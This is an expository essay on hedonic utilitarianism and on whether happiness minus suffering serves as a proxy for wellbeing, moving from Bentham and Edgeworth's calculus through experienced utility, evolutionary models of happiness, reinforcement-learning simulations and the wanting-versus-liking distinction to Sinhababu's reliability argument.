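# Hedonic utilitarianism and happiness minus suffering as a proxy for wellbeing

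## What happiness minus suffering means as a measure of value

Hedonic utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, counting everyone who can feel either. Jeremy Bentham set out its classic form in England in 1789, and John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth reworked it over the following century.

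"Happiness" here covers every pleasant experience, and "suffering" covers every unpleasant one. *Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2013) lists eating chocolate and having sex as pleasures alongside solving a problem, helping a friend and reading a novel. Neither word refers to satisfaction with one's life, so a woman's toothache counts as suffering even if she judges that her life is going very well. Older writers use "pleasure" and "pain" just as broadly.

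Philosophers have long disagreed about what different pleasant experiences have in common. Some think that pleasure is a single feeling that accompanies them all. Sidgwick looked for this feeling in his own experience and could not find it, and many philosophers since have held that an experience is pleasant when the person having it likes it. On either view, some experiences are more pleasant than others, and calculating happiness minus suffering starts from these differences.

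### Hedonism and hedonic utilitarianism

An individual's wellbeing is whatever is good for that individual. Hedonists hold that it consists only in the balance of happiness over suffering. On this view, money, health, knowledge and friends matter because of the pleasant experiences they bring and the unpleasant ones they prevent.

Two other theories compete with hedonism. Desire theorists hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for a person in themselves, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and usually happiness. Suppose a composer's quartet is played well in a distant city and she never hears about it. A hedonist would say that the performance did nothing for her. A desire theorist can say that she is better off if she wanted the performance itself, rather than news of it. An objective list theorist who counts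 achievement can say that her life is better for containing this achievement, even if she no longer cared about the piece.

Hedonism about wellbeing does not by itself imply anything about how people should act. Hedonic utilitarianism adds that wellbeing is the only thing that makes an outcome better or worse, that different individuals' wellbeing can be summed with everyone's counting equally, and that the right act is the one that produces the largest total. A hedonist can reject any of these claims. W. D. Ross, whom Heathwood quotes, imagined two universes with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate to call the first much better. A hedonist about wellbeing can agree with him, because the two universes may contain the same total wellbeing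 and differ only in whether it goes to those who deserve it. An egoist can also accept hedonism and care only about her own happiness.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes a case that challenges the requirement to maximise happiness. Someone has murdered a child in a small town, there are no suspects, and ethnic violence is spreading. If publicly executing an innocent friend were the only way to bring about the most happiness overall, a hedonic utilitarian would have to execute him. A hedonist about wellbeing can say as firmly as anyone that the execution is terrible for the friend, so the case is not an argument against that view of wellbeing.

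According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers rarely endorse hedonic utilitarianism, mainly because of its hedonism. Versions of utilitarianism that use another account of wellbeing are about as popular as the other leading theories of right action. Hedonic utilitarians therefore most need to defend their claim about what is good for a person.

### How the classical writers counted

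Bentham wrote for legislators, who need some way to compare the effects of laws. In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he lists seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain greater or less. The first four are intensity, duration, certainty, and propinquity (nearness in time), which apply to a single pleasure in one person. For judging an act, he adds fecundity (the chance that a pleasure leads to more pleasures, or a pain to more pains) and purity (the chance that a pleasure does not lead to pains, or a pain to pleasures). The last is extent, the number of people affected.

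Bentham's procedure is to value each pleasure and pain that an act causes one person, both at first and later, and subtract the total pain from the total pleasure. The same is done for every other person, and the balances are added together. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgement or vote, but he thought that the more closely real deliberation resembled this procedure, the closer it came to being exact.

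Bentham's list mixes what makes an experience valuable with what makes an act likely to produce valuable experiences. He partly saw this, writing that fecundity and purity belong strictly to the act. The encyclopedia goes further and treats only intensity and duration as valuable in themselves for an individual. That seems right, because a pleasure someone is having now is no better for having been likely beforehand. Later versions of the sum keep intensity, duration and the number of people, and treat the rest as aids to forecasting.

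Bentham held that the source of a pleasure does not affect its value, so push-pin, a parlour game, was worth as much as music or poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Critics called this a doctrine for swine. Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality. He held that pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments are more valuable, as pleasures, than bodily ones of equal intensity and duration, so a dissatisfied human being is better off than a satisfied pig. G. E. Moore and others have doubted that a hedonist can say this, because if one of two equally pleasant experiences is better, something besides pleasantness seems to make it better.

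In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick defines utilitarianism and greatest happiness in terms of amounts. Utilitarianism is the theory that the objectively right conduct is whatever will produce the most happiness on the whole, counting everyone whose happiness it affects. Greatest happiness is "the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain", where any amount of pain cancels an equal amount of pleasure. Some philosophers deny that pleasure and pain can cancel at all, but every version of happiness minus suffering assumes that they can.

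Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), turned the definition into an integral. The greatest possible happiness is the greatest possible value of

∫∫∫ dp dn dt

where dp is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, dn is one sentient individual and dt is an instant. In words, it is the number of enjoyers times the duration of the enjoyment times its degree. The just-noticeable step serves as the unit, and Edgeworth treated such steps as equal for all pleasures and all persons. Suppose that one pleasure stands twenty steps above zero and another stands ten. An hour of the first for one person is then worth as much as an hour of the second for two people, or two hours of it for one. He offered this as a practical axiom and admitted that it was no proof against "metaphysical subtleties". The admission was prudent. An experiment can find the point at which somebody notices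 a difference, but it takes a further assumption to conclude that my smallest step feels as large as yours.

Edgeworth also thought that people differ in their capacity for pleasure. One person has more of it than another if she gets more pleasure from the same means, and also more from the same addition to them. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, sets out the function from Edgeworth's first book, of 1877:

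pleasure of individual s = k × [f(y) − f(β)]

Here y is the stimulus or means that the individual receives, β is the threshold below which there is no pleasure, and k is the capacity. The curve f rises more and more slowly because each further unit of means adds less pleasure than the one before. When everyone has the same k and β, an equal division yields the most pleasure. When capacities differ, people with greater capacity should get more. Suppose ten units are divided between two people with capacities of 2 and 1, with f as the square root and both thresholds at zero. Giving each person five units yields a total pleasure of about 6.7. The best split, eight units for the first person and two for the second, yields about 7.1.

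In Edgeworth's formula, a unit of pleasure counts the same whoever feels it, and k is only the rate at which a person turns means into pleasure. The problem is how Edgeworth set k. He ranked capacity for pleasure by "order of evolution", placing a then famous gorilla called Mr. Pongo well below human beings, and he ranked human races, classes and sexes in the same way. He had no measurements and conceded that one could only "roughly discriminate" capacities. He appealed to heredity to dismiss the objection that education explains the differences. He did allow that in a famine the best division approaches equality even among unequals, because severe privation hurts so much. The historian Peter Newman held that Edgeworth had added eugenics to a harmless utilitarian framework, while Baccini thinks the hierarchy was in the framework from the start. The algebra does not settle this, since equal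 values of k give equal shares. But a utilitarian who wants to divide goods to maximise happiness has to choose values for k, and that choice largely determines who gets the goods.

### Feeling added up over time

Twentieth-century economists mostly gave up on measuring pleasure. They kept the word "utility" but used it for the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, called this decision utility and distinguished it from the older notion, experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an outcome is to live through. In their example, a man with profound amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility for him even though one of them hurts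 him.

Their basic quantity is instant utility, the hedonic value of a single moment. It runs above and below a neutral point, at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The total utility of an episode is the area between the curve of instant utility and the zero line, with stretches below the line counting as negative. Suppose that somebody's day contains three hours at +4, one hour at −6 and two hours at +1:

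(3 × 4) + (1 × −6) + (2 × 1) = 12 − 6 + 2 = +8

The other eighteen hours add nothing if they are neutral.

Kahneman and his co-authors did not simply assume that feelings add up like this. They derived it from axioms:

- Attaching a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
- Raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after.

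Given a technical continuity condition, these axioms hold if and only if episodes rank by the integral of v(u) over time, where u is instant utility and v is a nondecreasing function with v(0) = 0. Ranking by the plain sum of u, without v, requires a stronger axiom. It says that raising instant utility by the same amount for the same length of time in two episodes must not change their ranking. This amounts to treating the steps on the scale as equal in size.

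The +8 depends on that stronger axiom. If the scale gives only the order of feelings, v might keep the pleasant values the same but change −6 to −15. The day's total would then be 12 − 15 + 2 = −1, turning a good day into a bad one while still satisfying the first three axioms. The neutral point matters nearly as much. If it is set one step too low, the true readings for the six hours are +3, −7 and 0, and the total falls from +8 to +2.

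It also follows that order makes no difference. The hour at −6 lowers the total by the same amount at breakfast as at bedtime. One could object that a strenuous walk is worth less to someone who has spent the morning playing tennis than to someone who has sat at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the tennis changes how the walk feels, so the instant readings already include its effect. This is a good answer for the walk, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same feelings in reverse order. Anyone who thinks so has to reject an axiom, most naturally the one about replacing parts. Kahneman and colleagues also disagree with Bentham about nearness in time. They argue that someone making a choice may care more about today than about next year, but the total utility of an episode does not depend on when it is assessed.

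The paper draws on Bentham but does not go as far as endorsing his ethics. Its analysis applies where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard. Its theorems therefore show how a hedonist should add up experienced utility, but don't provide a reason to accept hedonism.

### What "proxy" can mean

A proxy is a quantity that people use in place of another that is harder to observe or pursue. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When inspectors judge schools by exam marks, teachers drill pupils for the exam, and marks can rise while understanding stays the same. Proxy failure occurs when pursuing the proxy makes the real target worse, as it would if the drilling reduced pupils' understanding.

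Critics of hedonic utilitarianism object to maximising the sum of happiness because they see pleasure and pain as signals, and maximising a signal risks destroying what it indicated. But "happiness is only a proxy" can mean three different things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What stands in | For what | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Feelings | Fitness: expected success in passing on one's genes | Facts about how pleasure and pain evolved and what they do |
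| Ethical | Feelings | Wellbeing | Arguments about what is good for a person |
| Measurement | Reports of feelings | Feelings | Comparison of reports with records made at the time |

The biological claim has considerable support. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal and pain as a "stop" signal. Salt tastes better to an animal short of sodium, and food stops being pleasant once the eater has had enough. They add that natural selection increases fitness, which does not necessarily produce creatures that feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible.

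Even if all of this is true, it does not prove the ethical claim. That also requires the premise that fitness, or something close to it, is what is good for us, which hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists do not believe. A woman who uses contraception and enjoys a long childless life has done poorly by the standard of fitness, but few people would call her life bad for that reason. Similarly, if sweetness signals energy-rich food, artificial sweetener gives a false signal, but a hedonist would still count its pleasant taste as a small gain if nothing bad followed.

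The ethical claim doesn't depend on the biology either. An objective list theorist might regard joy as a sign of friendship or achievement and distrust it when it occurs without them, regardless of how natural selection shaped it. Biology could still matter indirectly. For instance, someone might argue that evolution would have made us believe pleasure is good whether or not it is, but that argument needs additional premises.

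Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 volunteers each held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus more. Of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased by the end, 17 chose the longer trial. In a second group of 37 people, 65 per cent chose it.

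The paper's favoured explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end. Colonoscopy patients fit this pattern. Their procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied widely in length, yet duration had almost no correlation (0.03) with how bad they later rated the experience, while the average of the worst moment and the end correlated at 0.67. The episodes studied were short, and people sat or lay still while something was done to them, so the paper calls its findings illustrative. For episodes of this kind, the findings show that what people say and choose afterwards is a poor guide to how much they felt at the time.

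These results do not show that feelings are a poor guide to wellbeing. If anything, they suggest the opposite, because calling the longer trial a mistake assumes that the pain itself matters and that the memory of it does not settle the question. A desire theorist might reply that the volunteers got the trial they preferred, but people who compare hypothetical records of the two trials side by side almost always pick the shorter one.

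Better instruments would not settle whether happiness minus suffering is the right measure of wellbeing. Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would register a person's pleasure continuously. No such machine exists, though Kahneman and colleagues think the problem is difficult but not hopeless. In the colonoscopy research, an observer's running estimates of discomfort predicted patients' later ratings about as well as the patients' own running reports did, which suggests that people share something like a common scale. A perfect machine would close the gap between reports and feelings, but a desire theorist could accept all its readings and still hold that wellbeing depends on satisfying desires rather than on pleasure.

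Goodhart's law therefore applies to survey measures of happiness, but not obviously to happiness itself. If a government tried to raise people's answers to a happiness survey, a hedonist could cite the law, because the answers might improve without people feeling any better. But hedonists think wellbeing consists in happiness, so on their view a government that raised happiness itself would not be pursuing a proxy at the expense of wellbeing. A critic who wants to apply the law there has to show first that wellbeing consists in something other than happiness, and the evolution of pain does not show that.

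## What natural selection built pleasure and pain to do

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer held that pleasures accompany acts that benefit an organism and pains accompany acts that injure it. Sidgwick quotes his argument at length in *The Methods of Ethics*. Spencer replaces the word "pleasure" with "a feeling which we seek to bring into consciousness and retain there", and "pain" with a feeling we try to get rid of. He then imagines animals that cling to the feelings that come with injury and push away the feelings that come with eating or resting. Such animals would soon die out. In the species that survive, the feelings that animals seek must therefore, on average, accompany acts that keep them alive.

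Sidgwick did not dispute this as biology. He asked whether someone who wants to be happy could stop comparing pleasures and aim at self-preservation instead, trusting that pleasure would follow. That plan would use survival as a proxy for happiness, which reverses the biological claim that happiness is a proxy for something like survival. His objections bear on both ideas because they concern how loosely happiness and survival are linked.

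Spencer's "on the average" allows many exceptions. A species can survive with some harmful pleasures if it has other advantages. Spencer admitted that civilisation had badly disrupted the connection, and Sidgwick adds that people notoriously enjoy unhealthy habits and dislike following the rules of health. People also get keen pleasure from things that don't help them survive. Natural selection does not prevent this as long as something else keeps them alive, as private property did for the leisured classes of Sidgwick's day. Sidgwick knew of no evidence that a cultivated man with varied pleasures lives longer than a man with a dull routine.

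These objections still hold, so Spencer's argument supports only a rough correlation. It also does not explain familiar facts about pleasure, such as how quickly it fades and how much it depends on what other people have.

### Why the scale of happiness moves

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) explain both facts with a model in which happiness is a tool for ranking possible actions. In a full draft of the paper, Rayo and Becker (2005) use the example of a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She sees where the trees and the dangers are, picks the action with the highest expected happiness, and comes home with a yield that depends partly on her choice and partly on luck. The yield then makes her more or less happy.

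Genes could not specify the best action for a gatherer, because it depends on details of the day that only she can see. But selection can shape how happy a given amount of fruit makes her, since people whose happiness led them to gather more would tend to leave more descendants. "Fruit" stands here for any goal that helped people reproduce in the ancestral environment, including wealth, health, sex and the welfare of friends and kin. Rayo and Becker describe evolution as an employer designing a bonus scheme for a worker, as a metaphor for the end point of a long process of trial and error.

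If the body had no limits, any function that rose with the yield would work. The model adds two limits:

- Happiness has a ceiling and a floor, which the model sets at 1 and 0.
- A person cannot rank two actions if their expected happiness differs by no more than a small threshold, ε. She picks at random among the actions that she cannot tell apart from the best one.

Some physiological evidence supports the ceiling. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, cite research on neurons in the brain's pleasure centres. In that research, the neurons' firing rate at first rises roughly in line with electrical stimulation, then stops rising however strong the stimulation gets. For the threshold, they cite the many experiments in which people fail to notice small differences in what they see, hear or feel.

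Suppose ε is 0.05 and the woman can take one of two routes, with expected yields of 98 and 100 pieces of fruit. If her happiness climbs evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 200 pieces, the routes are worth 0.49 and 0.50 to her. The difference of 0.01 is too small to feel, so she may well take the worse route. If her happiness instead climbs evenly from 0 at 90 pieces to 1 at 110, the routes are worth 0.4 and 0.5, and she can feel the difference of 0.1. But all yields below 90 now feel equally bad and all yields above 110 feel equally good, so the narrower scale helps her only if it covers the yields she is likely to get. Rayo and Becker compare this adjustment of the scale to the pupil of an eye, which opens in the dark to bring out differences in brightness.

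They also work out the best possible function. Let f(y | best) be the probability density of each yield y under the best action, and f(y | worse) the density under the worst action that the woman still confuses with it. If V(y) is her happiness at yield y, the two actions differ in expected happiness by

∫ V(y) × [f(y | best) − f(y | worse)] dy

This difference is greatest when V is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. High yields are more likely under the better action and low yields under the worse one, so the bracket changes sign only once, from negative to positive as the yield rises. The best function is therefore a single step, with full happiness at or above some cut-off yield and none below it. As ε shrinks towards zero, the cut-off approaches the best action's average yield.

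A single step can still guide a fine choice because yields depend partly on luck, so a slightly better route has a slightly higher chance of reaching the cut-off. Suppose yields vary normally around their average with a standard deviation of 10, and the cut-off is 100. The better route reaches the cut-off 50 per cent of the time and the worse route about 42 per cent, so their expected happiness differs by 0.08, which is enough for her to feel. With a cut-off of 130, either route would succeed less than 0.2 per cent of the time, and the two would feel equally hopeless.

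The picture of total bliss or total misery should not be taken literally, because it follows from the assumption that extreme feelings put no strain on the body within the permitted range. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker assume instead that one level of happiness is best for the body and that larger departures from it cause more strain. For some forms of this strain, the step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve, steepest around the same reference point. Because the reference point moves, it matters more than the step.

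### What this implies for raising average happiness

Conditions tend to persist, so past yields help predict the next one. In the simplest version of the model, productivity drifts at random, so yesterday's yield is the best forecast of today's. The reference point then equals yesterday's yield, and the woman is happy only if she does at least as well as last time. If the reference point stayed fixed while the forest grew richer, every choice would eventually feel good and happiness would no longer help her choose. Rayo and Becker use this shifting reference point to explain adaptation, the fading of happiness or unhappiness as people get used to a change.

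Comparison with other people has a similar explanation. If everyone brings home a lot of fruit in a wet year, the woman's own large yield is little evidence that she chose well. Subtracting the average yield of her peers removes the luck that they all shared. When yields reflect both shared luck and lasting differences between people, the model combines the two corrections:

reference point = own last yield + (peers' average now − peers' average last time)

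Suppose a man always gathers 100 pieces a season, and his peers also average 100 until one season their average rises to 120 and stays there. That season, his reference point is 100 + 120 − 100 = 120, so his 100 falls short. The next season, his reference point returns to 100 + 120 − 120 = 100, and he is as happy as he was before the rise, because he has become used to gathering less than his peers. Similarly, a neighbour who recently became richer than him should bother him more than one who was always richer.

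Most of what the model explains was known before it was built, so the fact that it explains adaptation and envy is fairly weak evidence that it is right. Its general version makes a more specific prediction, that a person's own past income and her peers' past income affect her present happiness with equal weights and opposite signs. Surveys that track the same people's incomes and feelings for several years could test this.

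If the model is right, making people richer will not raise average happiness for long. Once the reference point matches what a person can expect, her happiness depends only on whether she does better than expected. Her expected happiness is therefore the same in every period, whatever her past yields, and with symmetrical luck it is one half. Doubling everyone's harvest would bring one happy season if people compared their yields only with their own past ones, and none if they also compared themselves with their peers. Rayo and Becker consider a tax policy that makes incomes rise throughout people's lives. This could raise happiness for a long time if the reference point mechanically followed past income. But if the reference point is a forecast, people will come to expect the rises and the benefit will disappear.

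Net happiness could still increase. In the model, 0 and 1 are only the floor and ceiling of happiness, and the neutral point could lie anywhere between them, so an average of one half could describe a mostly pleasant life or a mostly unpleasant one. If the life is pleasant, preventing early deaths adds to net happiness even when the average stays the same. People also adapt completely only to changes that their bodies can register and predict. Finally, changing the scale itself, perhaps with a drug, might make people happier without any more fruit. The drug would make happiness a worse guide to choosing routes, but a hedonist would mind this only if the bad choices led to less happiness later.

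Stennek (2022), in *Why known unknowns may be better than knowns*, challenges the step from coarse feelings to a moving scale by pointing out that people can learn from being unable to rank two actions. Suppose ε is 0.05 and actions A, B and C have expected happiness of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44. The woman can feel that A is better than C, but B feels the same as either. If B were at least as good as A, she would feel that B was better than C. She doesn't, so A must be better than B. Similar reasoning shows that B is better than C. According to Stennek, coarser feelings make this inference more powerful, and people who use it choose the best action almost regardless of how coarse their feelings are. Selection would then favour a different happiness function from the one that makes differences easiest to feel. This reply matters most for creatures that can reason about their own indecision, and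 it is harder to believe that the ancestors from which we inherited pleasure did so.

### Choosing by one scale and feeling by another

People considering a move to California usually expect to be much happier there, mostly because of the weather. In 1998 the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that Californians are no happier than other Americans. Here the decision utility that guides the choice seems to exceed the experienced utility that follows.

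Robson and Samuelson argue that natural selection could produce this kind of mistake even if it were shaping people to choose as well as possible. Their model keeps the limited range of happiness and the threshold, and adds a second choice whose results depend on the first. For example, a person decides whether to move, and later how to live where she ends up. She can best tell her options apart in the second choice if her scale has re-centred on the results of the first. But if she foresees the re-centring, she has less reason to take care over the first choice.

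Suppose that each stage is expected to add 10 units of fitness, so that a total of 20 is the dividing line between a happy and an unhappy outcome when she makes her first choice. The move goes unusually well and adds 16, then a little bad luck means the second stage adds only 8, for a total of 24. Beforehand she would have counted 24 as a clear success, but her dividing line has since moved up to 16 + 10 = 26, so she is unhappy. If instead the first stage adds only 4 and the second adds 12, the total of 16 would have looked like a failure in advance, but the line has dropped to 14 and she is happy. On average, outcomes that look very good or very bad beforehand feel less so when they arrive.

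One might expect selection to favour people who see this coming. Robson and Samuelson show why it would not. In some cases the re-centring gives a person the same expected happiness in the second stage whatever she did in the first, so if she foresaw it she would have no incentive to choose well. In other cases she would attend to the wrong things. One of their examples concerns an investment of size x, between 0 and 1. It costs x² in the first stage. If that loss carries over in full to the second stage, and the investment then returns 2x, total fitness is

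2x − 2x²

Someone who does not foresee the re-centring invests 0.5, which gives the highest possible total, 0.5. Someone who does foresee it realises that she will get used to the cost, so she ignores it and invests the maximum of 1. She looks extremely patient, but her total is zero, so she gains nothing from investing.

Some psychologists have concluded that people would choose better if they went by experienced utility. Robson and Samuelson reply that in their model this could only reduce fitness. They accept that conscious beings have no moral duty to maximise fitness, but they see little reason to prefer experienced utility as a standard either. A hedonist has a reason, because she thinks the happiness people end up feeling is what is good for them. For her, the model is a reason to doubt that people can reliably predict what will make them happy, or that the effort they put into getting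 something shows how happy it will make them.

### Learning faster by being dissatisfied

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) asked whether adaptation and comparison would be useful even to a creature that could feel every difference. They ran simulations using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In most of them, an agent moved around a small grid with walls, looking for food. It scored +1 whenever it was on the food square, −1 on a poisoned square and 0 elsewhere. The researchers wanted a high total score, but they could train the agent on a different reward if that made it learn better.

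They built this training reward from three components:

- The first was the score itself.
- The second, "Expect", was the score minus what the agent had learned to expect from that action.
- The third, "Compare", was the score minus a fixed aspiration level that the researchers chose.

The researchers tested seven designs, using the components alone, in pairs and all together. For every environment, they searched for each design's best settings and then compared the designs at those settings. The table gives the average total scores of four designs on a seven-by-seven grid.

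| Environment | Score only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent may stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the agent explore. Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 is in a corridor of four squares with food at the far end. The first square is empty, so the agent receives a reward of −0.95 and lowers its estimate of that square. The next square is untried and its estimate is still zero, so the agent moves on. It soon reaches the food, receives 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and stays. An agent trained on the score alone receives zero on every empty square, so it wanders back and forth until it finds the food by chance.

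Expectations helped when the food moved. The agent trained on the score alone had come to value the old food square so highly that it stayed there long after the food had gone. The agents whose rewards also depended on comparisons or expectations had never valued the square as much, and they received a large negative reward when they found it empty, so they left sooner.

Dubey and colleagues treat the training reward as the agent's happiness at each moment, though they admit that this is simplistic. Agents with a very low aspiration level were the happiest but did badly. For example, an agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a small positive reward from every empty square and will probably never find the food. Agents with a very high aspiration level were miserable and also did badly. The agents that scored highest were usually moderately unhappy for part of their lives.

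Comparison could also hurt performance. On a larger grid with rarer rewards, where reaching the food sent the agent elsewhere, the Compare-only agent averaged 103, while the agent that also used expectations averaged 130. In a simplified version of this grid, where reaching the food always sent the agent back to its starting point, the Compare-only agent learned to assign that point such a low value that it began to avoid the food. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to reach it when one would have been enough.

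In another set of simulations, agents chose among ten options that gave random rewards around different averages. When the averages were nearly equal, agents with aspirations scored about 4,790, the same as agents without them, and were unhappier throughout. When the averages kept changing, the agent that scored highest was one whose aspiration level rose at every step. It scored 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent trained on the score alone, but its happiness fell as its score grew.

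These results add to Rayo and Becker's account, because the agents had no ceiling on their happiness and no trouble detecting small differences. But they do not show that success requires dissatisfaction. When the ten options had clearly different and stable averages, a standard algorithm that favours options it knows little about scored 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best agent with aspirations, although it did less well after the researchers suddenly shuffled the payoffs. The agents also count as unhappy only if we call the training reward "happiness". Subtracting the same amount from every reward in the grid leaves the best route to the food unchanged, and affects learning only through the agent's current estimates. The simulations cannot show whether a creature that learned this way would feel bad.

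### Whether feelings represent fitness

Some patients with excruciating chronic pain have had a part of the brain called the anterior cingulate cortex surgically removed. Afterwards they say they still feel the pain but do not mind it. Morphine similarly makes pain less unpleasant without weakening the sensation. Kozuch (2018), in *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)*, uses these cases to separate the sensation of pain from its affect, the part that makes it hurt. A hedonist counts only the affect as suffering.

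Kozuch asks what affect represents. A visual experience can represent a cube, but it is less clear what the unpleasantness of a sore throat and a cut finger could both represent. An earlier proposal held that unpleasantness represents harm to the body. Kozuch objects that being left out of a group or seeing one's child badly injured hurts without harming the body. Similarly, an orgasm is intensely pleasant but has no extraordinary health benefit.

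His own answer is that affect represents the average effect of a type of event on fitness. Pleasant and unpleasant experiences motivate people to repeat or avoid the kind of event that caused them, and the motivation grows with the strength of the feeling. People whose feelings match the consequences for fitness should therefore leave more descendants. Someone who enjoyed being injured would do badly, but so would someone who found a scratched arm agonising, because he might refuse to crawl through a thicket to a meal he needed. Sex has a high average effect even though most instances do not lead to a child, because the few that do increase fitness so much.

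Kozuch claims only that selection pushes towards a match, not that the match is close. He says vaccination hurts, even though it protects people, because it is too recent for selection to have affected how it feels. Childbirth hurts because the birth canal is barely wide enough for a baby's head. A migraine is probably a false alarm, in which the nervous system responds as if to a head injury. He attributes drug addiction and overeating to the difference between modern life and the environment in which people evolved.

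These replies are plausible one at a time, but together they make the theory hard to refute. Kozuch adopts an account on which a feeling represents whatever it would vary with under ideal conditions, so he can attribute almost any mismatch to conditions that were not ideal. The theory is also in some tension with adaptation. If pleasure depends on whether an outcome beats expectations, the same meal can delight a hungry traveller and disappoint a rich man, so its pleasantness does not represent the average value of meals. Kozuch could say that affect represents how much better or worse an event is for fitness than the person could have expected, which would fit the economic models better than his original claim does.

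Even if pleasure and pain do represent fitness, that doesn't settle whether their evolutionary origin undermines our justification for believing that pleasure is good.

### Wanting something without liking it

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that rats would repeat any action that sent current through an electrode in a particular part of their brains. *The Two Facets of Pleasure* (Sizer 2013), a philosopher's review of this research, reports that the rats preferred the stimulation to food, water, sex and caring for their young, and would have starved if nobody had removed them from the apparatus. Olds and Milner concluded that they had found a pleasure centre. Later researchers traced a circuit of pathways that use the chemical dopamine, and found similar circuits in humans, reptiles and a species of roundworm.

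Dopamine activity rises before an animal reaches its goal and drops sharply just before it gets there, when a different system, which responds to opioids, takes over. This timing counts against what was for decades the natural interpretation, that dopamine produces pleasure and the rats were in bliss. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge therefore distinguishes wanting, the motivation to seek something out, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but they depend on separate processes in the brain.

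Motivation and pleasure can also diverge in behaviour. Kozuch mentions addicts who are strongly driven to take a drug they find unpleasant, and a 2003 experiment by Susana Peciña and colleagues in which a reward made genetically altered mice more motivated without producing more signs of pleasure. He treats these as malfunctions, and says his theory needs feelings to guide motivation only with some reliability. That is a fair defence, since selection can act on a connection that usually holds. But the cases show that an observer cannot use how hard an animal works for a reward to judge how much pleasure it gets. The rats' behaviour is therefore strong evidence that they wanted the stimulation, but much weaker evidence that they enjoyed it.

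The distinction between wanting and liking exposes a gap in Spencer's argument. He defined pleasure as a feeling that we seek to have and keep, then showed that creatures which sought harmful things would die out. This establishes only that wanting must on average go with survival. Selection acts on behavior, so it shapes liking only to the extent that liking affects behavior or is a by-product of something else that does. The later models have the same problem. In Rayo and Becker's model, one quantity both guides the choice and is the feeling that follows it. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that they blurred wanting and liking. If the two are separate, rising aspirations might keep people striving without making them feel any worse, and people might also keep striving for things that no longer give them pleasure.

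Sizer argues that the word "pleasure" covers both the excitement of pursuit and the contentment of getting what one was after, so the dopamine system may still have something to do with pleasure. She thinks philosophers have disagreed about the nature of pleasure partly because they had different kinds in mind. If she is right, the rats may have been enjoying a kind of endless anticipation. A hedonist can count that as happiness if it felt good, but we cannot tell from the lever-pressing alone whether it did. Likewise, checking a phone a hundred times a day does not show that a person enjoys it.

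## The view that pleasure is good in itself and pain bad in itself

Hedonists can accept everything biologists say about the function of pleasure and pain and still hold that pleasure is good in itself and pain bad in itself. "In itself" means apart from anything the feeling causes, prevents or indicates. An unpleasant visit to the dentist can be worthwhile because it prevents a toothache, but the toothache would be bad even if it had no further effects. Philosophers call the value of the visit instrumental and the badness of the toothache intrinsic.

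Many people who reject hedonism agree that pleasure is intrinsically good. Hedonists also claim that nothing else is. They need arguments for both claims, and an argument for the first may not support the second.

### Introspection as a source of moral knowledge

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), defends both claims by asking how reliably people form moral beliefs. His "reliability argument" has three premises:

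- The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
- Introspection on experience reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
- No other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, its reliability is 95.4 per cent. Someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should think it 95.4 per cent likely to be true. We can't count the true moral beliefs a process produces without already knowing which ones are true. Sinhababu suggests that we instead look at how well the process does on questions that aren't moral, check whether it produces moral beliefs that contradict one another, or ask whether its history makes it likely to be reliable.

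Introspection is generally accurate on non-moral questions. Someone who seems to hear a trumpet can tell that her experience is loud, even if she is dreaming. Sinhababu thinks that attending to a pleasure reveals its goodness in the same way. He compares introspection to Galileo's telescope, which had proved accurate about distant things on earth and so deserved trust when it showed moons around Jupiter. Because introspection concerns only experience, it produces no beliefs about which acts are right or which traits are virtues.

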